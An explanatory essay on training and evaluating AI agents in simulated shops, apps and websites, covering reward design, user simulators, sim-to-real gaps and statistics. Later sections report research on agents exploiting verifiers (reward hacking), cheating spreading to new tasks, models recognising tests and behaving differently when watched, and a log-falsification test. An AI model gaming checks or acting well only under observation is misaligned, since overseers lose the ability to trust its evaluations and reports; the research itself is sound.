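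Cursor also left out the division by the standard deviation because it can magnify trivial differences in reward, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Suppose all eight attempts refund £40, but four make an unnecessary tool call and lose 0.01 of their reward. The mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so dividing gives advantages of +1 and −1. The unnecessary call then affects training about as much as the difference between a right and a wrong refund would. Without the division, the advantages are +0.005 and −0.005.

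None of this works with a live customer, because the shop can't repeat the same request eight times from the same starting state. Once the agent has refunded the lamp, the order has changed. The shop could group eight different customers instead, but then differences in the results would partly reflect differences in their orders. For example, an agent that always refunds the whole order is right whenever the order contains one item, so training would reinforce this bad habit on those easy cases.

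Simulated practice can also improve an agent without retraining it. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026) describes agents doing long office tasks on simulated computers filled with synthetic files. The system wrote down skills drawn from the agents' experience, and these improved later performance. The gains grew with the number of simulations.

### Copying real software

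Agents can rarely practise on a company's live systems. *EnterpriseSynth* (2026) points out that an exploring agent could corrupt data or trigger destructive actions, that live calls are slow and limited in number, and that few internal systems have a safe copy to practise on. Collecting practice data is slow and expensive even with public services, according to *BehaviorPilot* (2026), because of paid access, request limits and outages. Developers therefore copy the software, write a simpler substitute for it, or have a language model generate the tools' replies.

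To train Composer 2, released in March 2026, Cursor built a very close copy of the environment its live product runs in. Each attempt at a task runs in its own virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, with a full programming environment that can include a browser. The model works in the same harness as the live product. Some tools, such as code search, depend on Cursor's servers, so Cursor runs a separate copy of its server software for training. Cursor can also save a machine's files and memory partway through a task and start new copies from that point.

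Cursor deliberately made its training environment differ from the live one in some ways. The training versions of some tools check their inputs more strictly, to teach the model to be precise, and the company removes certain tools altogether. A filter on internet traffic limits effects on the outside world. Containment can fail, however. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access.

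The reward depended on whether the code was correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice, with extra terms for style and communication. Even in a close copy, the model picked up unwanted habits, at times leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or no longer using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watched for such habits during training and adjusted the rewards.

| Test | Base model (Kimi K2.5) | Composer 1.5 | Composer 2 |
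|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 44.2% | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 47.9% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 65.9% | 73.7% |

All these scores come from Cursor's own harness. The base model's developer reported 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual using a different harness, and measured from that score, the gain on that test would be almost nothing. The improvement was largest on CursorBench, as one would expect from training in copies of Cursor sessions, because its tasks come from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median CursorBench solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the requests are much shorter and vaguer than those in the public tests.

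The table doesn't isolate the effect of simulated practice, because Composer 2 also had further pretraining on code. But scores on held-out tasks rose throughout reinforcement learning, so it contributed some of the gain. The chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed also rose, which suggests that the model learned to solve new problems and didn't just become more consistent on those it could already solve.

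### Letting a language model invent the tools' replies

Building a copy like Cursor's takes a large engineering team. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) tested Simia, a much cheaper method in which a language model makes up the tools' responses, so no real tools are needed. When the agent asks for a customer's details, the model reads the conversation so far, the tool's specification and one example trace, then invents a plausible record with a name, email address and date of birth.

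Training had two stages. In the first, GPT-5 and o4-mini used about 5,000 original airline and retail customer service conversations to produce 90,000 new ones, complete with the tools' replies, and smaller models learned to imitate them. In the second, a smaller model was trained with GRPO, making 16 attempts per task, while o4-mini generated each tool result and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. The final tests used τ²-bench, a corrected successor to τ-bench that has working simulated tools.

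| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average success, airline and retail |
|---|---|
| None | 23.8% |
| Imitating the 5,000 original conversations | 35.7% |
| Imitating the 90,000 invented ones | 49.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with invented replies | 51.0% |

Most of the gain came from imitation, and reinforcement learning added less than two points. The invented conversations were useful even when they didn't increase the amount of data. In a comparison on another small model, training on 5,000 of them gave better results on τ²-bench than training on the 5,000 originals, and similar results on two other groups of tests.

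Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of practice directly on OfficeBench, which tests work across programs such as calendars and spreadsheets. On tasks involving two programs, reinforcement learning with simulated replies raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 57.8% to 64.7%, while practice with the benchmark's own tools raised it only to 60.8%. One trace suggests a reason. When the agent chose a bad time for a meeting, the benchmark's calendar returned a fixed error message, whereas o4-mini, simulating the calendar, explained that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break, which the agent could use to find a better time. This is a single comparison with one small model, but it shows that agents can sometimes learn more from a less faithful environment.

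When a model invents the tool replies, nothing outside its own text keeps track of the state, so an order tool could price the lamp at £40 in one reply and £45 in the next. Without a database, there is also no final state to compare, so if o4-mini overlooked the extra £65 in a trace, the agent would earn a full reward for overpaying. *Agent World Model* (2026) favours environments written in code because code controls how the state changes and keeps it consistent.

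Other systems combine invented replies with real data or working code. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) describes DreamGym, a system from Meta in which the model that invents the replies can draw on a store of real interactions. DreamGym also creates new tasks to challenge the agent as it improves. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that agents that practised in DreamGym first did over 40% better than agents trained from scratch in the real environment, with less than 10% of the real data. In both studies, "real" refers to a benchmark's working tools or websites, not to a business with customers.

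*CompoWorld* (2026) writes tools in code where it can and uses a model only for those it can't, because leaving them out would remove every task that depends on them. The shop could likewise program its orders and refunds exactly, since they are simple, and use a model to write the courier's delivery notes, which are varied and untidy.

### Practice environments for businesses

Some environments reproduce a particular company's work so that an agent can practise before release. *RAISE* generates conversations between an agent and simulated users, executes the agent's tool calls, and saves the conversations for later use. It scores them with a program written for each task and with a language model that grades them against a written standard. The developer can then train the agent to imitate the good conversations, use reinforcement learning, or rewrite the agent's instructions. The shop could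 therefore use one environment to compare rewriting the instructions with retraining, which is more expensive.

Others train agents in invented companies to build more general abilities. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) introduces Surge AI's CoreCraft, a simulated customer-support organisation with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, such as customers and orders. Its developers report that the skills agents learn there carry over to other tasks. *AgentMercury* (2026) likewise found that training in generated business environments improved results in mathematics, coding and scientific computing as well as in office work. If these results hold, a developer may not need an exact copy of every customer's systems, although an agent would still need to know each customer's own rules, such as a shop's returns policy.

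A generated environment can contain bugs. If the simulated refund tool wrongly adds £5 for postage, the agent may learn to subtract £5 from every request, and would then underpay real customers. *AgentMercury* runs each new environment and tests its structure automatically. *CompoWorld* reports that it was hard to check every environment individually, and judges them mainly by whether training in them helped. That test can show that the environments are useful on average, but it can miss faults in individual ones.

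*EnterpriseSynth* generates sequences of calls using only the written specification of a company's programming interface, then checks that the data in each call have the right type, all without running anything. This can teach an agent to fill in fields with the right type of data, but not to refund the right amount, because £105 and £40 are both valid numbers.

### Testing for reliability

A customer meets the agent once and has no use for its average. The stricter measure that Yao and colleagues used in τ-bench, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, is called pass^k. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then

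pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that is right 90% of the time passes eight attempts in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ = 0.43). The chance that all k attempts succeed is called pass^k. Coding tests often use pass@k instead, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass^3 is 73% and pass@3 is 99.9%. Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, while pass^k suits tasks like refunds, where every attempt reaches a customer.

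Over a whole test suite, pass^k is the average of pᵏ across the tasks, and it can separate agents with the same average success:

| Agent | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Solves each of 100 tasks 90% of the time | 90% | 43% |
| Always solves 90 tasks and never solves the other 10 | 90% | 90% |

The second agent is easier to fix because the developer can read the ten failures and probably find a missing rule or tool. The first might fail anywhere, so it may need retraining or a check before each refund.

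Models with similar success rates on single attempts can differ more in how consistently they succeed. On the retail half of τ²-bench, the largest model that Li and colleagues trained succeeded on 61.7% of single attempts, compared with 63.2% for xLAM-2-70B. When all three attempts had to succeed, the scores were 38.6% and 46.5%.

Measuring pass^k takes some care. If 9 of 10 runs succeed, it is tempting to calculate 0.9⁸, but the 0.9 is itself an estimate, and raising such estimates to a high power gives answers that are too high on average. The better method is to ask what share of all possible sets of k runs contains only successes. For c successes in n runs, that is

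C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 9 successes in 10 and k = 8, the result is 9/45, or 20%. A single estimate from ten runs is still very uncertain, so the developer should average over many tasks.

Even single attempts remain difficult when the simulated business is large. *Argo-Bench* (2026) simulates a New York food-delivery company with 81 million orders, in a database of 235 tables that must be consistent with one another. Agents do jobs such as forecasting or banning fraudulent accounts, and the verifier scores the consequences against facts about the simulated company that the agent can't see. The best of the 14 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the 210 tasks. Models often analysed the wrong quantity or pursued the wrong objective, which could lead to the wrong decision even when they did the work competently.

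### Comparing versions before release

The case for simulation is strongest when a developer must choose between two versions of an agent. Live customers bring each version different problems, while in the simulated shop both versions face the same lamp, customer instructions and date, and their failures don't affect real customers. The developer can also generate difficult cases on demand. If one real order in a thousand combines a broken item with a sound one, the shop would need about 500,000 orders to see 500 such cases, but the developer can generate that many in an afternoon.

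Running each task many times makes small differences between two versions of an agent easier to detect. With 20 runs of each of 100 tasks, chance typically moves the difference between the versions by only about one percentage point, so a fall from 90% to 87% would stand out, whereas a single run of each task would often miss it. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that batches of 100 simulated conversations at Nubank, a digital bank, ran in under ten minutes. At that pace, the 4,000 conversations needed to compare both versions would take less than seven hours, even if the batches ran one after another.

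*AT-AT* (2026) used this kind of comparison to test a program that rewrites an agent's tools and their descriptions. On tasks held back from the rewriting, the new tools raised success in τ²-bench's telecoms section by 7.25 percentage points. The researchers used a paired permutation test to check whether this gain was due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, the difference between them on each task would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the test flips the signs of these differences at random many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. This happened rarely enough for the gain to be statistically significant. Because each task is compared with itself, variation in difficulty between tasks doesn't obscure the result.

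Nubank's simulations also caught simpler faults before they reached customers. One configuration lacked the software that turns the model's output into tool calls. In the shop, a fault like that would stop the agent from looking up any order, and a few simulated conversations would reveal it.

Nubank's engineers spent most of their effort connecting the simulation to the product. They had to keep updating the tool formats, examples and login procedures to match production. The test agent used the live tools' formats but received artificial replies, so the simulation could show whether it called the right tools in the right order, but not whether the live systems would respond as expected. The bank bases its release decisions on live results as well as simulated ones.

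*CARE* freezes its test cases once they are created, so it tests every candidate in that period on the same set. A candidate's score applies only to those cases and that version of the policy, and even a large set may miss situations that matter. *CARE* therefore also compares each candidate with the current agent on live traffic.

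## How simulated users and tasks differ from real ones

An agent can pass every test in a simulated shop and still do badly with real customers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a definition of this problem from robotics:

sim-to-real gap = score in simulation − score in the real setting

The gap between simulated and real performance is the difference between the same agent's scores on simulated and real requests, using the same measure of success. If a shop's agent resolves 90% of simulated requests and 70% of real ones, the gap is 20 percentage points.

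An agent's score in simulation can differ from its score in production because simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones, the simulated software lacks faults that the live software has, or the verifier rewards something the shop doesn't want. These errors can cancel out, as when easy customers raise the simulated score and an overly strict verifier lowers it, so equal scores don't prove that the simulation is realistic.

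### Customers who are too easy to help

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of simulated users by replacing them with people. They recruited 451 adults online to play the customers in 165 of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. Each participant read the customer's instructions, talked to an agent running on GPT-5.2 and filled in a survey. Three separate groups covered the same tasks. The researchers also ran the tasks with each of 31 language models as the user simulator, using the same agent and verifier.

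The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time, so changing only the users could shift its success rate by about 14 points.

The simulators were more polite than people and wrote longer messages. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers without being asked. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to accuse the agent or complain that a rule was ridiculous, whereas simulators often tried another approach.

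A simulated user who gives the relevant details in her first message could make the agent's task easier. In the imagined shop, a simulated customer might open by saying that the lamp is broken, the kettle works and she wants £40 back. A real customer might write only "my order came broken". The agent then has to ask which item she means, and if it doesn't, it may refund the whole £105.

The experiment didn't vary these behaviours one at a time, so it can't show which of them raised the success rate. Some of the difference may also come from participants misreading their instructions. If a person asks for the wrong flight, the database will end up in the wrong state however well the agent performs. People playing a customer also have no money at stake, so real customers might be less patient still.

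### How the index works

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine their comparisons into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores:

| Part of the index | People compared with other people | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information given per message | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification and uncertainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
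| Effect on the agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Agreement with people's ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The first four scores come from counting features of the messages, mostly by matching words and patterns. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

200 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

This is 100 when the two values are equal. For short messages, GPT-4o's 1% against people's 29% gives 200 × 1/30, or about 7.

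For the fifth score, the researchers sort the tasks into five bands by difficulty. In each band, they calculate the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. They average these differences, giving more weight to bands with more tasks, and subtract the result from 100. DeepSeek-V3.1's score of 88.1 therefore means the success rates differed by about 12 percentage points on average. The sixth score compares the simulator's answers to the survey with people's answers.

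The three groups differed from one another, so people score below 100. Comparing the groups gives a realistic ceiling, and the best simulator scored almost 17 points below it.

A developer should look at the six parts as well as the average, because a simulator can do well on some and badly on others. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by 9.6 points, close to the 8.1-point difference between groups of people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also instructed GPT-5-mini to imitate the human behaviour they had found. Some features became more realistic, but on 50 tasks the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the error in success rates grew from 18 points to 29. A shop that wants to predict its agent's success rate should therefore choose a simulator by the fifth score, even if the simulated customers sound too polite.

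### Simulated users in coding and writing

A simulator needs to reproduce the variation among real users as well as their average behavior. Suppose half of a shop's customers are curt and half are chatty. A simulator that is always moderately friendly might match their average message length without resembling either group.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared the full range of behaviour of 24 simulators with that of real users. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and had each simulator pursue the same goals as the real users. A language model described how each user made requests, gave context and responded, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

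Let P be the share of real conversations in each cluster, Q the share of simulated ones, and M the average of the two. The distance between real and simulated users is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS = ½ × sum of P log(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q log(Q/M)

It is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. It rises when the simulator misses behaviour that real users show or adds behaviour that they rarely show.

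Two matched sets of real users were 0.028 apart on coding and 0.020 apart on writing. The closest simulator on coding was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.246 from real users. The closest on writing was UserLM-8b, at 0.411, even though its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at 0.466 on writing. Its simulated programmers asked for alternatives and rejected suggestions much as real ones did, but they missed the terse, commanding style of some real users and expressed too much thanks and enthusiasm.

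Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to simulate the user in each conversation reduced the distance slightly, to 0.226 on coding and 0.459 on writing. If the distance between real users is the best a simulator could achieve, the combination closed about 9% of Gemini's remaining gap on coding and less than 2% on writing.

Mixing simulators helps when they make different mistakes. If one simulator were always curt and another always chatty, using each for half of the conversations would reproduce the shop's customers in the example above. But a mixture can't produce behaviour that neither simulator has, and it can be worse than the better simulator alone. For example, adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to the open model gemma-4-31B-it increased the distance on coding from 0.297 to 0.346.

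Part of the measured gap may come from differences between the assistants rather than from the simulated users. The real users talked to older versions of ChatGPT and the simulated users to the newer Qwen3.5-122B, which probably gave them less to complain about. The conversations were also with chatbots rather than agents using tools.

The two studies got very different results for one simulator, HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people. It nearly tied for best on coding in the study by Mehri and colleagues, but its index of 46.9 on τ-bench was among the lowest. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results of such models to trouble following complicated instructions. A simulator that works in one setting therefore needs to be compared with people again before a developer relies on it in another.

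### Missing records, old pages and tidy requests

Simulated software can be unrealistic because it lacks data the real system holds. An agent that makes the right call to look up a customer will still fail if nobody copied that customer's record into the simulated database. *MCP-Persona* (2026), which tests agents on simulated personal apps, loads the same records into the simulated and real tools before comparing them, so that a missing user isn't mistaken for a fault in the tool's logic.

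Simulated tasks can also leave out whole steps. *WebHarbor* (2026) points out that tests on live websites largely omit logging in and making lasting changes, and that an earlier set of 11 copied websites started with the user already logged in. An agent trained on those copies would get no practice handling an expired password.

Copies also go out of date. Some environments replay stored web pages, which makes training repeatable. *Weblica* (2026) uses this method and acknowledges that stored pages give only a narrow, partial view of a live site. In the shop, a copy from March would still show the lamp at £40 after the price had changed. It would also contain only the pages visited during recording, so an agent that took another route might reach a dead end.

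Errors are hard to imitate because each service has its own. *MCP-Persona* found that a simpler simulator returned generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes. An agent needs those details to decide what to do next, because it can't tell from "Request failed" whether to wait and retry, log in again or correct the order number.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such differences affect accuracy. It changed 199 clean tool requests in 22 ways, each based on a documented failure or a published study. Across 21 models, typos and rewording reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Accuracy fell by about 30% when the first tool call returned an error, such as a timeout, and by about 40% when tools had misleading names or descriptions of their speed and cost.

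These figures measure how badly an agent copes once a fault has occurred. Every conversation in the timeout tests contained an error, so if only 1% of the shop's conversations did, the overall loss would be closer to 0.3%. The faults were simulated, and most of the models were small.

The language simulated users write in may matter more than their tidy spelling. In research cited by Liu, Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of tool calls when the request was in English and 28.5% when it was in Chinese. Models often chose the right tool but filled in values in the user's language when the software expected English. These errors would not appear in a simulated shop where every customer speaks English.

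One remedy is to vary the training environment so that it is more likely to cover real conditions. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues trained a small model on requests with typos, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions. Its accuracy on clean requests stayed about the same, and it closed about 27% of the gap caused by tool errors, even though it had not been trained on any. They suggest it learned to keep trying.

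### From simulated apps to live ones

The most direct test is to train an agent in simulation and then try it on live software. In *GUI-GENESIS*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) did this with the mini-apps that people use inside WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, to order food, shop and use public services. For each of 969 training tasks, a language model wrote a small imitation app based on screenshots and actions from the real app. Each imitation included a program that checked whether the agent had succeeded.

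The researchers then tested the agents on 149 new tasks in the live apps, and people judged the results. They also built imitations of those tasks and scored the agents on them in two ways.

| Training | Live apps, judged by people | Imitation apps, judged by a program | Imitation apps, judged by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.9% | 38.9% | 63.8% |
| In live apps | 40.9% | 44.3% | 63.8% |
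| In imitation apps, with program rewards | 42.3% | 49.0% | 71.8% |

After training in the imitations, the agent solved 15 more imitation tasks than before and 8 more live ones, so about half of the improvement carried over to the live apps. It also did better than the agent trained in the live apps by two tasks out of 149, a difference that could easily be chance.

The choice of judge mattered more than the difference between the apps. For the agent trained in imitations, the program's score was 7 points above the live result, and the model's was 30 points above. The model judged success from what the screen showed and often marked incomplete work as successful. In one case, it failed to detect that the agent had chosen the wrong stops for a taxi ride.

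*Fara-1.5* (2026), a report on Microsoft's agents for using computers, provides further evidence that skills learned on simulated websites carry over to real ones. The researchers built copies of four websites, including GitHub and a recipe site, and trained a model on tasks completed successfully in the copies. Its success rate on the live sites was 83.4%, compared with 73.4% for a model trained only on other sites. The copies differed from the originals in layout, advertisements and loading times. The better model also had more training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on the copies.

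### When the verifier and the user disagree

A simulation can have realistic users and software and still reward the wrong result. In the experiment with people, users judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check and in 67% of those that passed. They judged the other 33% of passing conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful. Passing the check was therefore almost unrelated to whether the user was satisfied. Users also gave both groups nearly the same ratings for efficiency, how human the agent seemed and the conversation overall.

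The verifier may have been right in some of those cases. A user can't see the database and may believe an agent that falsely reports success. Users may also dislike a correct refusal. If an airline doesn't allow a ticket change, the agent earns 1 for leaving the booking alone, but the customer hasn't got what she wanted. But an exact comparison can also reject a different solution that is just as good, and other researchers have found mistakes in the tasks and scoring of this version of τ-bench.

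The shop needs the verifier to catch mistakes that please the customer, such as the £105 refund, and it needs the customer's feedback to learn whether the agent was slow or irritating. A simulated customer's feedback is a poor substitute for a real customer's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, though it judged task success slightly more strictly.

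### Exploiting the verifier

Agents can also pass a verifier without completing the task. In a coding task, for example, an agent might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) calls a coding task hackable if its tests accept a solution that behaves differently from the correct one.

Such weaknesses are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks. Researchers told three leading models to cheat without showing them the verifier's code, and the models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used test of agents that work in a terminal, 47 of 89 tasks had an exploit. These figures measure how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often agents cheat unprompted.

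During training, an exploit can spread because the verifier rewards it as much as a correct solution. Suppose an agent solves the task in 30 of 100 attempts and exploits the verifier in another 10, for a score of 40%. If the exploit is easier to repeat, training may lead to 25 correct solutions and 45 exploits. The score rises to 70% while the agent gets worse at the task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates this pattern in small experiments. The developer can't detect the decline from the rewards alone, because correct answers and mistakes that the verifier accepts are rewarded alike.

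In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether learned exploits carry over to other tasks. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that it could exploit, then gave it new programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions. It could pass these tests only by cheating or by writing code for the special case. Its rate of doing so rose from 3% to 38%.

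Cheating spread much less to other kinds of work, rising only slightly on a set of larger software repairs and on short written tasks with obvious loopholes, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". The researchers also trained versions of the model to follow written principles, including a rule never to game an evaluation. These versions still learned to cheat on the programming problems, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating.

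It is less clear whether such habits lead to wider misbehaviour. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites earlier research in which models that learned to cheat in real training environments also acted against their developers' intentions in other settings. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) ran some of the tests from that research on a model from partway through o3's training and found no such misbehaviour. But that model had rarely succeeded in cheating during training, so the result is weak evidence about models that have learned to cheat often.

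### Agents that recognise a test

A test is less informative if the agent can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The agent can sometimes recognize a simulation by its unrealistic details, such as customers who are unusually polite and state every relevant fact at once.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records came from a test or from real use. A model's score was the chance that it gave a random test record a higher "test" rating than a random real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models.

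This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they think about being tested while working or change their behaviour as a result. Looking for remarks such as "this seems to be a test" can miss awareness, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rate of such remarks in safety tests and live traffic, and warns that their absence doesn't prove the model is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models it examined.

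If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result becomes weak evidence. Let b be the rate at which it breaks a rule when it thinks the situation is real, and d the share of tests that it recognises and in which it therefore behaves well. Then

rate of violations in the test = (1 − d) × b

Suppose an agent commits violations in 1% of real interactions (b = 1%). If it never recognises that it is being tested, the chance of seeing no violations in 1,000 independent tests is less than one in 20,000. If it recognises 90% of tests and commits no violations in those (d = 90%), the violation rate in testing falls to 0.1% and the chance of seeing none rises to 37%. Running more tests of the same kind will not remove this bias, because the agent will recognise most of those too.

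The bias can also go the other way. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it believes its actions there have no consequences. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, or cheat because it knows someone is scoring the task.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, says the company imitates users' computers as closely as possible in training because the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one. When it does, it tries tricks that earn a higher reward in the fake environment and behaves differently in production. Cassano gives no figures for how often this happens.

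Training may make models think more about how others will judge them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a part of o3's training meant only to improve its abilities. In tests of whether o3 would disobey instructions or deceive people, the share of attempts in which it wrote that it was being tested for this rose from 2% to 20.6%. They worry that a model could learn to behave well only when it expects someone to be checking.

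It is also hard to confirm that later training has solved the problem. In one test that gave o3 an incentive to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between this stage and the model's release, and reasoning about oversight or scoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for its own sake or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being watched.

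### How faithful a simulation has to be

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) argues that the sim-to-real gap is much smaller for websites than for robots, provided that the copy has the same functions and changes state in the same way. A button that adds an item to a basket can do exactly the same thing in a copy, whereas a robot has to cope with friction and worn parts. A simulated shop can also teach an agent to refund an item without reproducing the shop's advertisements. The paper's experiments used test websites as stand-ins for real services, but the WeChat and Microsoft results on live software support its argument.

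The realism a simulation needs depends on what the developer wants to learn. If a simulated shop runs the same refund code as the live one and that code drops the second item from a refund, the fault is real even if the simulated customer was unrealistically polite. To estimate how many customers will receive too small a refund, the simulation also needs a realistic mix of orders and customers.

Some errors also do more damage than others. An agent trained on a slightly wrong page layout may still learn where to look for the refund button, but the faulty refund tool that adds £5 for postage could teach it to refund too little. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) checked simulated websites for faults before training an agent in them. The agent scored 6 to 16.5 points higher on three outside benchmarks than one trained in unchecked environments. It was also trained with more detailed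 rewards, so the checks may not account for the whole gain.

Developers can also measure a verifier's errors before training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared seven deliberately flawed verifiers with an exact one. A verifier's tendency to be too generous or too strict, and the answers it misjudged, predicted how training would go wrong. Checking during training also helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a strong verifier's scores with those of a panel of other models. The scores stayed close throughout training, though the panel judged 15–28% of the answers that the verifier newly credited to be wrong.

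Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend running most comparisons with simulated users and then repeating a smaller set with people, covering easy and hard tasks in each domain. If the shop's new agent beats the old one with simulated customers but not with real ones, the shop shouldn't rely on the simulated ranking.

Such checks have to continue as the agent changes, because training in a simulation can widen the gap. In the WeChat experiment, the original agent scored 2 points higher in the imitation apps, where the program judged success, than in the live ones. After training in imitation apps, the difference was 7 points. A developer who measured the gap only once and kept subtracting 2 points would have overestimated the new agent's live success rate by about 5 points.

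## Replaying real interactions with a changed agent

A log records what one version of an agent did. Before releasing a new version, the developer wants to know what it would have done with the same customers. The shop's log shows that the old agent refunded £105 for a broken lamp, but not whether the new agent would have asked about the kettle or what the customer would have answered.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes two ways to answer this kind of question from old data, using the system that places advertisements on Bing. The first is to run the new version on the recorded inputs, which works if the developer knows how everything between the changed part and the final result behaves. This is easy for an image classifier, because the pictures and their correct labels stay the same whatever the classifier answers. It is harder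 with customers, whose replies depend on what the agent wrote. The second way is to keep the recorded results and change how much each one counts.

### Reweighting the log

Suppose 1,000 customers send the shop the same message, "my order came broken". In 20% of the conversations, the old agent asks which item is broken, and in the rest it goes straight to a refund. It refunds the right amount 95% of the time when it has asked and 70% when it hasn't, or 75% overall. The new agent would ask 60% of the time.

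Importance weighting multiplies each recorded result by the new agent's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the old agent's. Conversations with the question get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the others get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The 190 correct refunds that followed a question then count as 570, and the 560 others count as 280. This gives an estimate of 850 correct refunds out of 1,000, or 85%, without testing the new agent on customers.

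For a task with several steps, the weight of a trace is the product of the ratios at every step:

w = product over all steps t of [ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here aₜ is the action at step t, sₜ is everything the agent had seen by then, and π is each version's probability of taking that action. A few traces can have very large weights, and the estimate then depends almost entirely on them. As a rule of thumb, n weighted traces carry about as much information as n / mean(w²) traces from the new agent itself. In the example, the mean of w² is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 2, so the 1,000 conversations carry about as much information as 500 from the new agent.

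If the steps are independent, these means multiply. A mean squared ratio of 1.1 per step is a modest change, about what happens when an agent that chose between two options equally often starts choosing one of them 66% of the time. Over a long task it is ruinous:

| Steps in the task | Mean squared weight | What a million traces are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 909,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 386,000 |
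| 50 | 117 | 8,500 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 73 |

*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proved that the number of traces needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even with a variant of the method designed to reduce noise. Bottou and colleagues handle extreme weights by discarding the traces that have them and calculating how far the discarded part could change the answer. That worked for advertisements, where they reweighted a single decision per page, but on a 100-step task the discarded part could be nearly everything.

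*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the product of per-step probability ratios by comparing how often the old and new versions of the agent reach each state. This helps when many traces pass through the same states. For a language model, the state is all the text so far, so two long traces rarely share one.

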